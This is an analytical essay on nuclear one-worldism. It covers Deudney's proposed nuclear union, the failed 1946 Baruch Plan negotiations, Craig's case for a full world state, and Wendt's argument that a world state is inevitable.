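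Deudney's best historical example is the United States before the Civil War, which he analysed in *The Philadelphian System* (1995). Thirteen states that might have become rivals like those of Europe agreed in 1787 to a union that limited both the states and the central government. The states gave up the right to make treaties or keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, though they kept their militias. The central government had courts, taxes and a small army, still only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860. The founders divided this government into branches that could block one another. For more than seventy years no state conquered another and no president ruled by force.

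Then eleven states tried to leave the union, and more than 600,000 people died in the war that followed. The example shows that an order of mutual restraint can exist on a large scale and for a long time, but can fail when its members disagree deeply enough, as the states did over slavery. The union survived because one side won a war and built a much stronger central government. Nuclear-armed members of a world union couldn't settle a quarrel that way. The Americans of 1787 also had a common language, a recent common war and European empires on their borders, and Deudney says the world can't have the last of these.

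### Why old protections became dangerous

Governments have traditionally protected their people by gathering as much force as they can, keeping it ready and using it when necessary. Deudney calls this the "real-state" mode of protection. He thinks it suits a world in which violence is scarce and slow, where a state that can't assemble an army in time loses to one that can. When muskets are limited and take weeks to arrive, having more of them sooner makes people safer.

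Nuclear missiles have made violence abundant and fast. At the height of the Cold War, the superpowers had explosive power equal to several tonnes of TNT for every person on Earth. Building more warheads added little protection because the existing ones could already destroy any country. Keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes increased the chance of a war by mistake, since leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning was genuine. Deudney instead recommends having fewer weapons, making them slower to use, and giving any one person less power over them. He calls this practice "republican federal" and regards arms control as an early form of it.

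Deudney applied this reasoning to automation as early as 1983, in his short book *Whole Earth Security*. He warned that as weapons got faster, governments would be tempted to take humans out of the decision and rely on what he called "destruction entrusted automatic devices", or D.E.A.D. He has otherwise mentioned AI mainly in passing, as one of the technologies that people now think about in the manner of H. G. Wells.

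Deterrence poses a difficulty for calling the real-state mode obsolete. Like that mode, it relies on concentrated force held ready for use, and its proponents say it has kept the peace between the nuclear powers. Deudney doesn't deny that deterrence has some effect, and he keeps a diluted form of it in his own plan.

### Nuclear one-worldism and its versions

Deudney, like Herz, is a nuclear one-worlder. Nuclear one-worlders have disagreed widely about what should replace the present system of states, and the 2024 chapter sorts out the main positions.

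In Deudney's summary, the American writer James Burnham took an imperial position in the late 1940s. He wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, and then to form a world government. Conquest may still have been possible in those few years. A committee at the University of Chicago proposed a complete federal state for the world, with a liberal democratic constitution. Other federalists wanted a minimal world state that held all the nuclear weapons and left everything else to existing governments. Deudney describes Morgenthau's position as tragic, because Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but had to wait until people felt a loyalty to the world like their loyalty to their nations.

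All these writers worried that a world state might become despotic, and they proposed many checks to prevent it. Deudney doubts that any of the checks was strong enough to rely on. The writers started with an armed world state and then tried to work out how to control it. His own proposal never concentrates armed force in one place, so nobody has to control it afterwards.

### How the union would work

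Deudney proposes "whole earth security", a union of states under a nuclear constitution. States would form it through successively deeper arms control agreements. No member could possess deployed nuclear weapons, and ideally no international body would have more than a minimal capacity for violence. The union would be confederal, so its members could legally withdraw. It would regulate only the most destructive technologies and the places beyond national borders where states deploy them, such as the oceans and orbital space. Existing governments would keep control of taxes, schools and most laws.

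The most important part concerns fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium needed to build any nuclear bomb. Deudney says the world's entire stock would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. States would first make a full inventory, then stop producing plutonium, cut back uranium enrichment and dismantle their deployed weapons.

That leaves the question of what to do with the remaining material and know-how. A world guardian could keep the last bombs, or states could burn the material in reactors and bury the rest. Deudney expects the nuclear powers to resist both options, and prefers what he calls recessed deterrents. Each member would keep the ability to rebuild some weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites with their own air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would constantly monitor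 one another's sites.

Suppose Russia broke the agreement and began assembling bombs. Monitors would notice, and the other members would start assembling their own. Russia might be a few weeks ahead, but its first handful of bombs could not destroy all the fortified sites, so it would gain little and soon face several rearmed opponents. A false alarm of an attack couldn't start a nuclear war, because nobody would have anything to launch. Deudney calls this lengthening the fuse. He adds that arms control has always dealt mostly with the missiles and aircraft that carry the weapons, and he thinks a complete ban on ballistic missiles deserves more attention than it gets.

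This is an ingenious arrangement, but it depends on finding almost all fissile material. The world has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, and the Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms, so an inventory that missed one per cent would leave enough for several hundred bombs. The economist Thomas Schelling also argued in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that governments without bombs would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, so any serious crisis could set off a race to rearm in which each was afraid of finishing last. Deudney's fortified sites partly address this problem by reducing the advantage of rearming first, but they don't help much against a country that never declared all its material.

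Other measures deal with new weapons. States would publish the results of their weapons tests or, better still, test only in cooperation with everyone else. They would also open their laboratories, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950. Deudney's model is the Antarctic Treaty, which keeps Antarctica free of weapons and lets its members inspect one another's stations at short notice. He admits that opening weapons laboratories would be radical, but expects people to get used to it.

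Other measures concern who can decide to use a weapon. An American president can now order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and Deudney thinks such arrangements have made nuclear states more despotic and secretive. He would require several separate authorities to agree. In the version he considered in *Bounding Power*, a world agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only under set conditions. This requirement would be reckless if a leader had ten minutes to respond, but it is reasonable when a weapon takes weeks to rebuild. States would write matching rules into their own constitutions, and courts in any country could try officials, including heads of state, who broke them.

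Finally, the members would teach the same lessons about nuclear war in their schools, and their leaders would meet regularly to swear loyalty to the constitution. Deudney even suggests setting off a nuclear bomb now and then somewhere remote, with the officials responsible for nuclear weapons sitting as close as safety allows. This would address a real problem, since almost nobody now in office has ever seen a nuclear explosion. States without nuclear weapons could start the lessons and ceremonies right away and press the nuclear states to join.

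Whether such a union leaves anarchy behind seems to depend on its courts, which could convict a foreign official only if the official's own government or another one was willing to make the arrest. Craig thinks only a monopoly of force will make a great power obey the rules. Deudney relies on each member's ability to rearm, which is a real restraint, but states also restrain one another this way under anarchy. The right to withdraw makes the union even less distinct from anarchy. Still, whether or not it counts as anarchy, a world in which nuclear war takes weeks to prepare would be much safer than one in which it takes minutes.

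### Repair, reform and revolution

Deudney sorts answers to the nuclear problem into three schools. Members of the first, the repair school, see nuclear weapons as one more in a long series of military inventions. They want a large and varied arsenal and expect further inventions to counter existing ones. Many think arms control is a waste of effort, and Deudney quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who called it "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Deudney judges that this school has had the most influence on what nuclear states do.

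Members of the reform school rely on deterrence and want governments to keep it stable through diplomacy and arms control. Most worry about accidents and runaway crises, but they want to make the system of states safer rather than replace it. Robert Jervis and others in this camp popularized the phrase "the nuclear revolution" for the change that deterrence brought to strategy. Deudney objects that a change that leaves states and anarchy in place is a moderate reform. He reserves "revolution" for the one-worlders' claim that survival requires a different political order.

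Both the reformers and Deudney would welcome a ban on producing fissile material, fewer missiles and longer warning times. They would disagree when a state had to dismantle its last deployed weapon. Reformers think those weapons keep everyone careful, while Deudney thinks the ability to rebuild them would be enough. The disagreement depends on how likely deterrence is to fail over the long run. Deudney's case has grown stronger in some respects since the 1940s, with new evidence about close calls and nuclear winter, and with the worry that a terrorist group might get a bomb and have no territory to retaliate against. But Deudney says that how likely deterrence is to fail, and what would happen after a nuclear weapon was used, are essentially unanswerable questions. He says in the Theory Talks interview that every position on nuclear weapons therefore rests on weaker foundations than people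 should be comfortable with, and that must include his own.

### Can anyone measure it?

Deudney's central claim is that intense violence interdependence and anarchy can't be combined safely. Testing this requires a way to tell when violence interdependence is intense without first checking whether anarchy has become unsafe. Otherwise "intense" would just mean "too much for anarchy", and the claim would be true by definition.

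Deudney does offer measurable material facts, chiefly the amount of destructive power and the speed at which it can arrive. His figures are sometimes loose. In the 2024 chapter he writes that the speed of transport rose about ten thousand times between railways and ballistic missiles. A train of 1900 might have reached 100 kilometres an hour and a long-range missile reaches about 25,000, which is a factor of 250 but still an enormous change.

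The threshold is harder to locate. Athens killed the men of Melos and enslaved everyone else, and Rome did much the same to Carthage. If the ability to annihilate a neighbour makes violence interdependence intense, then it was already intense between ancient cities, and the sequence from city to planet fails. A better definition would add speed, so that violence interdependence is intense when each side can destroy the other before the other has time to prevent it. Rome had to besiege Carthage for three years and defeat its defenders before it could destroy the city, while a nuclear power can kill most of an enemy's population in an afternoon with the enemy's army still intact. This definition doesn't mention anarchy, and it puts the change at about the right time, around 1960 for the United States and the Soviet Union.

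It also means that evidence can count against the claim. By this standard the superpowers lived in a first anarchy for decades, and neither destroyed the other. A defender of Deudney can reply that security means a low risk of destruction, and that two people who survive a game of Russian roulette were never safe. That is fair, but it makes the test depend on the size of the risk, which Deudney says nobody can know. Medieval Iceland is a smaller case. From about 930 to 1262 it had laws and courts but no king or police. Anyone could kill a neighbour, and those who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment themselves. The island eventually fell into civil war and accepted the Norwegian king, which fits the theory, but that took more than three centuries.

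Another problem is that violence interdependence is a relationship between pairs of actors. It may be intense between the United States and Russia, but Bolivia and Nepal can barely hurt each other. Bolivia is exposed to the American arsenal but can't hit back, so that relationship isn't interdependence. Everyone is at risk because a large nuclear war would affect the climate and the food supply. The whole world therefore has an interest in controlling a handful of arsenals, but it doesn't obviously follow that everyone needs to come under a common authority. Deudney's limits on what the union may regulate suggest that he would partly agree.

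### From needed to expected

When Deudney calls an arrangement functional, he means that it would keep people safe in a given material setting. He says that his arguments "are not centered on explaining what has or what will happen" but answer the question of what to do. This protects him from some of the evidence against Herz. If small states lasted for centuries after gunpowder, they may still have been less safe than larger ones. But it also means that we can learn much less about the future from history. In the 2016 interview, Deudney also comes closer to a forecast, saying that the world will either leave anarchy or suffer a catastrophic war. He sets no date, so any year in which neither happens is compatible with the forecast.

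Selection is one of a few ways a need can turn into an outcome. If many political units compete, the badly adapted ones disappear, and eventually most of those left are well adapted, even if nobody planned it. This can't work for the world as a whole, because there is only one world, and no better-governed one can replace it if it fails to adapt.

Another is foresight, where people see what they need and build it. Deudney's best example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985. Soviet doctrine held that material forces shape politics and that history moves through class conflict. As the 2024 chapter describes it, Gorbachev and his advisers decided that nuclear weapons had changed the material forces, so humanity's interests now came before those of any class. Soviet scientists had been discussing arms control with Western colleagues for years, and Gorbachev listened to some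 of them. Ronald Reagan disliked nuclear weapons as much as Gorbachev did. Their diplomacy helped end the Cold War and produced deep cuts in both arsenals.

So ideas like these can influence a superpower. But this required two unusual leaders in office at the same time, and neither country gave up its deterrent. From about 2000, governments began to abandon the arms control agreements. Deudney blames the states that failed to maintain them rather than arms control itself. He may be right, but a system of mutual restraint has to survive leaders who dislike it, and this one didn't. It also lacked most of the institutions he recommends, so one could equally say that his remedy has never been tried. Inoguchi complained in 2008 that *Bounding Power* left the route to world government unclear, and asked how anyone could get there without the violence and rigid hierarchy that the theory is supposed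 to prevent.

The remaining possibility is that people learn from a disaster. *Bounding Power* suggested that states might not accept the necessary controls until after a nuclear war, and Deudney, like many others, used to hope that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform or even revolution. By 2016 he was less confident that "the deluge will lead to the covenant". He thought that nuclear use was becoming more likely and that it might instead set off a long period of more arms racing and nuclear use.

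## The 1946 plan for atomic control and the case for a full world state

In 1946, governments negotiated over something close to Deudney's union. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere. No government has come closer to acting on the argument that nuclear weapons require a power above states. The talks failed within the year, and Craig thinks the way they failed shows that only a full world state could control these weapons.

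### Why inspection was not enough

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep it to itself. Two months later the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee assigned the work to five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who ran a government power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

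In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a system in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Making fuel for peaceful reactors involves most of the same steps as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from mining onwards. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students. Few talented people would want the job, and those who took it would not know to look for kinds of plant they had never heard of. Every government would also know that its rivals could switch their plants to making bombs, and this fear would give it a reason to start a secret project.

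The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do most research, use radioactive tracers in medicine and operate small reactors under licence. Inspection would be much easier because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do its own research, which would attract good scientists and keep it from falling behind anyone trying to evade it.

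The plan would not have created a world state, because the consultants expected the Authority to have at most a token guard, which couldn't stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized its share, the others could seize theirs and start building bombs too. Deudney's recessed deterrents rest on much the same idea.

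At the start, though, all the plants and bombs were American. Barnard and colleagues left the order of the steps to negotiation, and did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. They assured American readers that their country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed partway through, and a Soviet reader could see that too.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations Commission in June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and most of its powers but added penalties. Governments would agree on swift punishment for anyone who held a bomb illegally, separated material for one, seized the Authority's property or ran a dangerous project without a licence. No country could protect a violator by using its veto in the Security Council, the United Nations body that can order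 sanctions or military action. Baruch argued that there would be no time for a long debate, since a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

Craig thinks Truman had already given up on international control and used Baruch's plan to blame Moscow for its failure. According to Craig, Baruch changed the original plan so that the United States would hand over no material or information until inspection was complete. The documents support only part of this. Baruch offered some information during the talks and more at each later stage, and the original plan had already allowed the United States to keep making bombs for a while. Baruch made a condition of something that plan had left open,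 but his real additions were the penalties and the ban on vetoes.

Craig also argues that signing would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment for the atomic project it had already begun. But Baruch's list covered projects that defied the Authority, so a government that joined and handed over its project should have been safe under the plan's terms, though Stalin had little reason to trust them. Acheson later wrote that the talk of punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. It's hard to see what it could have added, because punishing a great power means going to war with it, with or without a vote.

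American officials also had doubts. According to a paper in the State Department files, written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), no realistic system of inspection was yet in sight. State Department records of an August 1946 meeting show that Baruch's team had not decided whether any bombs should remain in the world, and didn't know how anyone would deal with a violator if none did. An admiral at the meeting worried that the public thought the United States had already agreed to destroy its bombs.

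### The Soviet answer and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with disarmament before international inspection. Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* called for a ban on making or using atomic weapons and would have required governments to destroy their existing ones within three months of ratifying the treaty. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee of the Commission in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that inspection could not guarantee peace. He wanted to leave sanctions to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

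Documents from Stalin's files, described by the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that some Soviet officials thought this position was weak. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose inspection altogether. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved it. This was a real concession, but it still let the Soviet Union veto any punishment.

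The Commission voted on 30 December 1946 to adopt a report based on the American proposals. Ten members were in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable home that evening, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), summarized Gromyko's objections. The report didn't place the control system under the Security Council, the rule against vetoes amounted to rewriting the United Nations Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The Australians complained that he wanted to go back to where the talks had stood in June. The Commission sent its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto kept the plan from going any further. (Craig places the vote itself in the Security Council, which is a slip.)

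Better terms probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center essay quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and knew Truman wouldn't either. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other's terms required. This supports Craig on the main point, even if he is too hard on Baruch.

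### Who goes first

Two governments can fail to disarm even if both would like to. Suppose each has to choose between disarming and secretly keeping some bombs. The invented numbers below show how much each government would value each outcome.

| | B disarms | B secretly keeps bombs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A disarms** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −100, B: 3 |
| **A secretly keeps bombs** | A: 3, B: −100 | A: 2, B: 2 |

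Both governments like joint disarmament best. But suppose A is only 99 per cent sure that B will disarm. A's average result is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 100, or 2.96, if it disarms, and 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 2, or 2.99, if it keeps some bombs. So A keeps its bombs, and B keeps its own for the same reason. If the result of disarming alone were −10 instead of −100, A would disarm if it were 93 per cent sure that B would. Craig quotes the Joint Chiefs as saying in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating was not good enough.

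The problem gets worse if a government's first choice is to be the only one with bombs. It will then cheat even if it trusts the other side, and only force can stop it. Gromyko's recollection fits either version of the problem, since Stalin may have wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, or because he was sure Truman would keep his.

The table assumes that both governments choose at once, but in 1946 each proposed a sequence of steps in which the other took the larger risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its atomic project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone knew whether inspection would work.

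Both the consultants and Baruch proposed carrying out the bargain in stages, which can help because neither side has to risk much at any one stage. But the stages could not have made the two sides equal. The Americans would still have known how to build a bomb after giving up their last one, so they could have rearmed faster.

### What Craig concludes

Craig concludes that governments will not give up nuclear weapons without near certainty that everyone else has done the same. The weapons are small and easy to hide, so an authority could provide this certainty only if it could search any country and overpower any government that resisted. It would therefore need a monopoly of force.

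An international atomic authority would have needed inspectors and soldiers, and in 1946 only the United States could have supplied enough of them. Stalin therefore saw international control as disguised American rule, and Craig thinks he was right. The Americans, too, would hardly have disarmed under an authority full of Soviet officials. So a great power will disarm only under an authority that is strong enough to control its rivals and that none of them might control.

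This reasoning assumes that a few hidden weapons would be decisive, which is not obvious. Baruch himself remarked that presumably no nation would think of starting a war with only one bomb. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1946, when it had about nine, and in 1948, when it had about fifty, but this didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin. A few hydrogen bombs on missiles would be much more frightening. Still, Craig's argument depends only on governments believing that a hidden bomb could be decisive, and the ones that negotiated in 1946 seem to have believed it.

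### The argument against Deudney

Craig uses the same reasoning against Deudney's union. If the union were strong enough for every state to rely on it for security, the United States, Russia and China would have to give up their own weapons, and none of them would do that unless it controlled the union. If the union also had to find every hidden bomb in the world, it would need so much power over its members that it would start to look like the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid.

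Craig adds that Deudney's union would in practice be American. In a 2012 paper with the political scientist John Ikenberry, Deudney called on the United States to promote liberal democracy around the world, and Craig thinks no other country could organize a liberal world order. Russia and China would refuse to join, so the union would have to stay heavily armed against them, and the world would be much as it is now. The union could wait for them to become liberal, but they might never do so. Or the United States could try to become strong enough to force them, but that would risk the war the union is supposed to prevent.

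Some of this doesn't apply to Deudney's proposal. The kind of union he describes wouldn't require its members to be liberal, and an American official would have no bombs to command. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reports a better reply from Deudney's 2019 answer to Craig. Deudney argued that all states want to survive, whatever their ideology, and that they are "far more likely" to agree on verifiable arms reductions than to create a central body and give it decisive military power.

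This seems right, though incomplete. Joining Craig's world state would require states to accept everything that makes them wary of arms control, including opening their borders to inspectors and giving up their bombs. They would also have to obey an army that a rival might take over. Whatever stops them from agreeing to arms control should also stop them from agreeing to a world state.

Craig can answer that the smaller step wouldn't make anyone safe, even if states could easily agree on it. Unfortunately, Deudney and Craig may both be right, because a frightened government might not trust a union as weak as Deudney's or accept a world state as strong as Craig's.

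Craig hopes that fear of nuclear war will lead the great powers to compromise, and insists that they must do so before such a war happens. Lewis-Jones complains that Craig never explains why this fear has not produced a compromise already. Lewis-Jones argues that governments keep nuclear weapons, even at the risk of destruction, because the weapons have become part of how those governments see themselves. This can't explain why the Soviet Union refused the 1946 plan for atomic control when it had no nuclear weapons, though it may be true of some governments today.

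### Morgenthau's impasse

In 1947 Hans Morgenthau called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster", but the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile changed his mind. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament would amount to setting up a world government, since nothing weaker could stop states from cheating. By 1961 he was writing that the nuclear danger was a reason to merge all nations into one world state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons.

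Morgenthau didn't think anyone could create a world state yet. As Craig explains, he believed that states arm because they compete for power, so they have to settle the competition before they can disarm. Diplomats could reduce the danger in places such as Berlin and negotiate some limits on weapons. But he thought they could not settle the Cold War, which would end only when one system proved better at meeting people's needs. The other ways to end it were for the West to disarm alone or to conquer the Soviet Union. Morgenthau rejected both, so the only option left was to muddle through.

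The Cold War ended when one of the two systems failed, much as Morgenthau had said it might. The United States and Russia still kept thousands of warheads each. A settlement between the main rivals may be necessary for a world state, but it wasn't enough to produce one.

### World government by threat of war

James Burnham argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that atomic weapons would be safe only if one power had a monopoly on them. He thought only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to get one. He therefore wanted the Americans to build what he openly called an empire, which would have decisive control over world affairs without needing to govern every country. He preferred to build it by persuasion but accepted the use of force where persuasion failed.

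Bertrand Russell had a similar idea, though people still argue about what he meant. From 1945 he wrote that the United States should lead a confederation that would monopolize atomic weapons, and should press the Soviet Union to join by threatening war. In November 1948 newspapers reported that he had told an audience at Westminster School that the West must either submit to Russia or fight it before it had the bomb. Russell replied that they had misreported him. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive war a Communist invention. Then in a BBC interview in 1959 he said it was entirely true that he had supported one, and that he didn't repent of it. He said he had expected the Russians to give way, but accepted that anyone making such a threat must be prepared to have their bluff called.

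Ronald Clark's 1975 biography collected much of the evidence against Russell's denials. The philosopher Ray Perkins defended him in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), arguing that he had supported a conditional threat and never an unprovoked attack. Russell did want to give the Soviet Union a chance to accept international control peacefully, but if Stalin had refused, the policy would have led to the same war. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* mentions Russell's proposal just after discussing the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles, which could make it seem later than it was. He made his remarks while only the United States had atomic bombs, and by 1958 he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

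A preventive war against the Soviet Union might not have produced a world government, even before the Soviets had the bomb. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The winner would have had to occupy the largest country in the world and prevent anyone else from building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, and a preventive war soon became far more dangerous.

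### Tyranny without an exit

Kant warned that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought laws lose their force as a government covers more territory, so he expected the despotism to crush people's better qualities and then collapse into anarchy. Yet he also held that reason points towards a world republic of free and equal citizens. He settled for a looser federation because he didn't think states would accept a republic under the conditions of his time.

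Deudney's version concerns physical safety more than freedom. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Many scholars think this is too high, but much lower estimates would still make governments about as deadly as wars.

A world state would have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse for repression, but governments don't always need that excuse. After Mao began the Great Leap Forward in 1958, tens of millions of Chinese people starved, though China was not fighting a major war. The government took grain from hungry peasants largely to meet its own economic plans.

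Those who want a world state can also reply that a tyranny may eventually end, while human extinction can't be reversed. Removing Hitler and the Khmer Rouge took foreign armies, but the Soviet Union collapsed without an invasion, so a tyranny can end without outside rescue. This reply is strongest for someone who thinks nuclear war is likely and would probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks deterrence will probably hold, or that most people would survive its failure, has less reason to risk a world tyranny.

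Craig accepts that the danger of tyranny is serious. He notes that by 1960 Morgenthau was asking how states could transfer control of atomic power without creating a universal tyranny. Like Morgenthau, Craig would treat tyranny as a problem to solve rather than a reason to give up, since he thinks the weaker alternatives can't work. His argument would be more convincing if he described a design that would prevent tyranny.

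### Civil war in place of war between states

Kenneth Waltz objected in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that attempts to form a world government would lead to preparations for world civil war. States would not hand their security to a central agency unless it could protect them from one another. The stronger and more hostile the members were, the more power the agency would need, and that added power would give each member more reason to fight for control of it.

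Waltz also pointed out that a government doesn't guarantee peace. Some of the worst wars of the nineteenth century took place inside states. The Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–1864) killed perhaps 20 million people, far more than any war between European states in the rest of the century after Napoleon's defeat. Reinhold Niebuhr had argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that a government can hold together a community that already exists but has little power to create one.

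The best reply is that a civil war might be terrible without being nuclear. If the world state had taken every nuclear weapon from its members, rebels would have to fight with other weapons. Humanity is more likely to survive a civil war like the Taiping Rebellion than a war between two states with large nuclear arsenals.

This works only if the central government keeps control of its weapons when its forces divide. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle while scientists were preparing an atomic test in the Algerian desert. The French set off the bomb on 25 April, before the revolt was over, and historians still disagree about whether they did so to keep it from the rebels. The Soviet breakup in 1991 is a more hopeful example. It left strategic nuclear weapons in four of the new countries. Nobody used them, and by 1996 Russia had collected all those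 outside its borders. But the republics mostly separated by agreement, and a world state fighting to hold itself together could not count on that.

A world state could avoid the risk of rebels capturing its nuclear weapons by not keeping any. It would then have to decide how to deal with someone who secretly builds a bomb when nobody else has one, a question Baruch's team left open in August 1946.

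## Wendt: why a world state is said to be inevitable

Craig hopes that fear of nuclear war will push governments into a world state, and Deudney thinks they may go on tolerating anarchy until it destroys them. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), argues instead that the international system develops towards a world state much as a puppy develops into a dog. He thinks people can slow the process or set it back, but that it will finish unless something from outside destroys the system first.

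The claim was surprising coming from Wendt, a leading constructivist. Constructivists hold that what states want depends on shared ideas about who they are, as well as on their weapons and wealth. Wendt had become known in 1992 for arguing that anarchy is what states make of it.

In a draft from January 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. In the article published that December, he changed this to 100–200 years, with a question mark. He says the theory doesn't depend on the date. However, he advises states to bargain now for good terms in the coming world constitution, and he admits that this makes sense only if the world state isn't too far off.

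### What would count as a world state

Wendt chose a demanding definition of a world state. It must have a monopoly of force, legitimacy, sovereignty and the ability to act as a single agent, four features that Craig later borrowed from him. To form one, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They would also have to give a common authority the final say over the use of force, with no right to opt out. Wendt thinks any looser arrangement would be temporary, because it couldn't hold a great power to account for its violence.

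Wendt is much less strict about the form a world state would take. Countries could keep control of their culture, economies and local politics. The world state wouldn't need a single ruler, or even an army of its own, since it could hire national armies to enforce its decisions. In a later lecture, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) compares these armies to the National Guard units of the fifty American states.

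A world state with only borrowed armies would have to persuade some of its members to march against another, which is very close to the voluntary collective security that Wendt says a world state must go beyond. The US federal government, by contrast, has soldiers of its own. When the governor of Arkansas used his National Guard to keep black students out of a school in Little Rock in 1957, President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and also sent in the 101st Airborne Division.

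### Explaining by the end-state

A teleological explanation accounts for a process by the end it is heading towards. Scientists look for causes that come before their effects, so they have mostly distrusted such explanations since the seventeenth century. Wendt answers that nobody can fully explain how an embryo develops without mentioning the adult. A structure already present in the embryo, such as its DNA, limits what it can turn into. The embryo has no goal, and its future state doesn't cause its development.

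Wendt thinks such processes combine influences from below and from above. To illustrate influence from below, he cites Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of an all-white neighbourhood in which families differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. When the first black family arrives, the least tolerant white families leave. More black families move in, the next least tolerant leave, and eventually no white families remain, though almost none of them had objected to a mixed neighbourhood. The result came from many people following their own local rules, without anyone planning it.

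The influence from above comes from the system as a whole. Wendt's example is Waltz's theory of the balance of power, in which states that fail to match their rivals' strength tend to disappear. The states that survive behave as the theory predicts, whether or not they understand why.

The last element is a stable end-state. A marble dropped into a bowl may roll around in many ways, but it will come to rest at the bottom. Wendt thinks world politics is similar. Each political arrangement solves one problem and exposes another, which leads to a new arrangement, until the system reaches one that nothing inside it can upset.

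Wendt admits that it is hard to know how the international system will turn out, because there is only one and it hasn't finished developing. People know how puppies turn out because they have watched many of them grow up. He suggests looking at whether political units have merged over time, how existing states formed, and whether computer models of competing states produce the same result. This evidence is relevant, but the system could still settle into some arrangement short of a world state. Wendt therefore has to show that every such arrangement is unstable.

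### Why weapons are not enough

Wendt takes the material half of his theory from Herz and Deudney, who argued that missiles and nuclear weapons had made separate states too easy to destroy. He thinks Deudney treats new weapons as coming from outside politics, whenever inventors happen to produce them. That is why Deudney can say only that a world authority is needed, or at most probable.

Wendt adds that the security dilemma itself produces the weapons. A state that fears its neighbours looks for a better weapon than theirs. If the weapon wins wars, the neighbours have to copy it or be conquered, and then every state needs a still better one. Anarchy therefore tends to make war increasingly destructive, and so undermines itself.

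Competition doesn't always lead states to build more destructive weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, but both superpowers then moved towards smaller and more accurate warheads, which were more useful to their armed forces. Wendt's argument requires little more than that war between them would be suicidal, and the arms race had already made it so by then.

Wendt doesn't think weapons alone will produce a world state, though, and he takes two objections from Gregory Kavka's *Nuclear Weapons and World Government*. The first is that deterrence makes states safer than people in Hobbes's state of nature, provided their leaders aren't suicidal. A man who kills his sleeping neighbour may survive to take the neighbour's field, but a government that attacks another nuclear power can't expect to survive the retaliation. States may therefore prefer a nuclear stand-off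 to giving up their sovereignty, as the superpowers did throughout the Cold War.

Kavka's other objection is that Hobbes was writing for people who already had a sovereign. Hobbes warned them what would happen if they stopped obeying, which is different from explaining how people without a sovereign could create one. People without a sovereign might all be better off with one and still not trust each other enough to set it up.

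Even if they managed it, the sovereign would have to rule through soldiers and police, who are armed and could turn on one another. If a stronger force has to control them, something else has to control that force, and so on forever. David Hume made much the same point in 1741, when he wrote that a sultan might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards by their opinion.

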